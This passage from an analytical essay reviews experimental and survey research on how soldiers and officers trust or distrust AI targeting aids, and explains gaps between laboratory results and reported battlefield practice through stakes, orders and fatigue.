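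Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and judged by the results, it was. But following the robot was more reasonable than it sounds, given what participants knew. If a person who is right 72 per cent of the time believes that an independent partner is right 80 per cent of the time, they should think the partner more likely to be correct when they disagree, by 61 per cent to 39. Participants never learned whether they or the robot had been right, so they could not discover that it was guessing. Those who rated the robot as more intelligent were more likely to defer to it, and those who deferred had been less sure of their first answer.

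An Australian experiment produced almost the opposite result. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2024 (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). Each participant played the operator of a remote weapon protecting fellow soldiers, watched 12 video clips, and could shoot a person who appeared on screen. Some clips had correct or incorrect labels imitating those of object-recognition software, and others had none. The rules allowed participants to shoot only if they had positively identified hostile intent.

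The labels made no statistically significant difference to whether participants made the correct decision. Dobos and colleagues suggest that participants relied on their own eyes, perhaps because they had been warned that labels could be inaccurate. The warning probably does not fully explain the result, since Holbrook's robot also told people that it was fallible and that the decision was theirs. A more important difference may be that the Australians could look at the person while deciding, whereas Holbrook's participants had to remember a symbol shown for less than a second. Unlike the labels, the robot also spoke, gestured and openly disagreed with participants.

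The Australian cadets could not always rely on their own eyes. In one set of clips, a person came out of a cabin with either a rifle or a camera. If the published estimates are read as a logit model, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, then in the clearer footage participants decided correctly about 93 per cent of the time when the person had a rifle but only 29 per cent when the person had a camera. They seem to have shot most of the people carrying cameras. A correct label could have prevented many of these mistakes.

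Ignoring the labels was still defensible, because many were wrong and the cadets knew they might be. The experiment was also too small to rule out a moderate effect, which would matter to a commander. In the clearer cabin footage, clips with correct labels had the same estimated success rate as the average clip, about 70 per cent, but with a margin of error from roughly 61 to 78 per cent.

These two studies suggest that direct evidence protects people from bad advice, but can also lead them to neglect good advice when they misread what they see. An analyst with a clear video may behave more like the Australian cadets, while one who receives a score compiled from thousands of phone records has no picture to compare it with and is in a position closer to that of Holbrook's participants.

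### Stakes and personal risk

The Israeli experiments support the idea that people trust machines less when a mistake would be worse. They count against the rival idea that people defer to a machine because it lets them share the blame, which Dobos and colleagues call moral buffering. If moral buffering had been the stronger influence, heavy collateral damage should have made the aid more attractive, not less.

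High stakes don't guarantee caution, however. Holbrook and colleagues reminded participants that errors could mean the suffering and death of children. Participants reported taking the task seriously, but they still reversed most of their decisions when a robot disagreed. They resisted more if they had first identified the target as civilian, which suggests they were harder to persuade to kill than to hold fire.

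That asymmetry makes the Israeli result harder to interpret. When a strike would kill many civilians, an officer may be looking for a reason to refuse, and doubts about a machine provide one. Comparing the aid with a human analyst controls for a general reluctance to kill, but not for this selective use of doubt. Researchers could distinguish it from real distrust by having the aid recommend cancelling strikes to protect civilians. Officers who distrust the machine should discount that advice too, while those who mainly want to avoid civilian deaths should accept it readily.

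Risk to the decision-maker can have a different effect from risk to strangers. In a 2019 survey by Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider, troops who direct air strikes from the ground preferred crewed aircraft to drones. Humans flew both kinds of aircraft, so aversion to algorithms can't explain the preference. The troops' own lives could depend on the choice, and they may have trusted a pilot more if the pilot shared some of the danger. Differences in speed, weapons or what the crew could see might also justify the preference, regardless of trust.

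Personal danger can also make people more likely to rely on automation. The Patriot crew in 2003 thought they were under attack and could not wait for better evidence, whereas a ground controller choosing between two aircraft could reject one and still have support from the other. People who feel threatened probably prefer whatever seems most likely to keep them alive, whether or not it is automated.

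Surveys of serving officers also suggest that their trust is conditional. Kahn and colleagues cite Paul Lushenko's research, including a 2025 experiment in the US military, as showing that some military groups trust AI in theory but are conservative about how it should be used and overseen. That experiment used a conjoint design, in which researchers randomly vary several features of a scenario at once to estimate how much each one matters. For example, two officers might consider the same weapon under different degrees of human control.

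Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* describes a study in which American officers rated how much they would trust partnering with machines in a possible war against an adversary of similar strength. Each officer rated nine scenarios, drawn from thousands of possible combinations, that varied how the machines were used, the outcomes and the oversight. The officers doubted the merits of working in teams with machines. The author acknowledges that their age may have contributed.

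These ratings show what officers consider acceptable, and so what they might support when writing policy. They are weaker evidence of how the same officers would act on an AI recommendation, because a person can disapprove of a technology in a questionnaire and still use it when a commander orders a faster pace.

### How reluctant officers could approve everything

The Israeli experiments seem to conflict with accounts of officers in Gaza approving targets in seconds. One reader of Schneier on Security wondered whether participants had behaved differently because they were under scrutiny. That may partly explain the difference, but the experiments and the accounts could both be accurate even if every participant answered honestly, because refusing has different consequences in a survey than in a unit at war.

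Suppose an officer refuses a strike when:

*q* × *H* > *r*

Here *q* is the officer's estimate of the chance that the recommendation is wrong, *H* is how heavily a wrong strike would weigh on the officer, and *r* is what the officer loses by refusing. If *H* is 20 and the officer thinks the aid is wrong 20 per cent of the time and a human analyst 10 per cent, the expected burden of approving is 4 for the aid's recommendation and 2 for the analyst's.

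In a survey, an officer who refuses a strike loses only its imagined military value. If that loss, *r*, is 3, the officer approves the analyst's target and rejects the aid's, which looks like algorithm aversion. On duty, refusing may also hold up a queue and anger a superior who wants more targets. If this adds 5, *r* becomes 8 and the officer approves both targets, despite distrusting the aid as much as before.

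The clearest gap in the experiments is the absence of orders. Participants were free to accept or reject the advice, and no superior complained when they rejected it. An experiment on individual judgment can't detect whether people defer to advice because their organisation orders them to.

The studies also did not have participants work through a queue of recommendations over a long shift while new ones arrived. The West Point exercise included time pressure, but the median cadet finished the whole survey in 12 minutes. RUSI lists automation bias, pressure to produce targets and analyst fatigue as likely causes of the cursory checks reported from Gaza. A short survey can test for automation bias, but it can hardly produce the fatigue of a long campaign.

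Participants in most of the newer studies also had little time to develop the habits that users formed in the older reliability experiments. They were using the aid for the first time and made a dozen decisions or fewer.

One exception is *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), in which 62 American military cadets worked on command exercises with an assistant for three months. The assistant was a robot for 41 cadets and a human for 21. The cadets then faced a hypothetical choice between saving soldiers and saving civilians. Their assistant recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing all the civilians. Of the cadets with a robot, 48.8 per cent changed their answer, compared with 47.6 per cent of those with a human.

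Even after long acquaintance, therefore, a robot could still influence cadets, though not obviously more than a human could. The groups were so small that the comparison could have missed a true difference of 25 percentage points. The influence was also shallow, since 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer changed it again when the assistant then gave the opposite advice. About half of the 30 returned to their original answer.

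The dilemma had no correct answer, so changing one's mind was not an error. Tossell and colleagues also did not test whether three months of good detections had made cadets less careful about checking the next one. Their study is better evidence about persuasion than about the complacency that long experience with an accurate aid might produce.

Knowing that they are being studied could make people more cautious about AI in particular. Israeli personnel may have known that officers were criticized for following Lavender and wanted to show that they would not do the same. Random assignment does not remove this effect, because only participants who saw an AI recommendation had a reason to show independence from AI.

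Other artificial features have the opposite effect. Nobody dies when a participant makes a mistake, so participants might be more willing to accept a robot's suggestion than they would be in a real operation. Researchers also make advice wrong far more often than a useful aid would be, although participants may not find out. Laboratory results therefore do not necessarily all exaggerate aversion.

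Another limitation is that three of the military studies used cadets, few of whom are likely to have approved real targets. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating their experiment with sergeants, members of other services and officers later in their careers. Older officers might know more about the evidence behind a target, but might also have spent longer in organisations that reward speed.

Kahn and colleagues also suggest team experiments to study the effect of procedures. Researchers could order some teams to clear a queue and let others set their own pace. They could then ask each member privately how much they trusted the aid, to learn whether the orders had changed members' trust or only their willingness to act on it.
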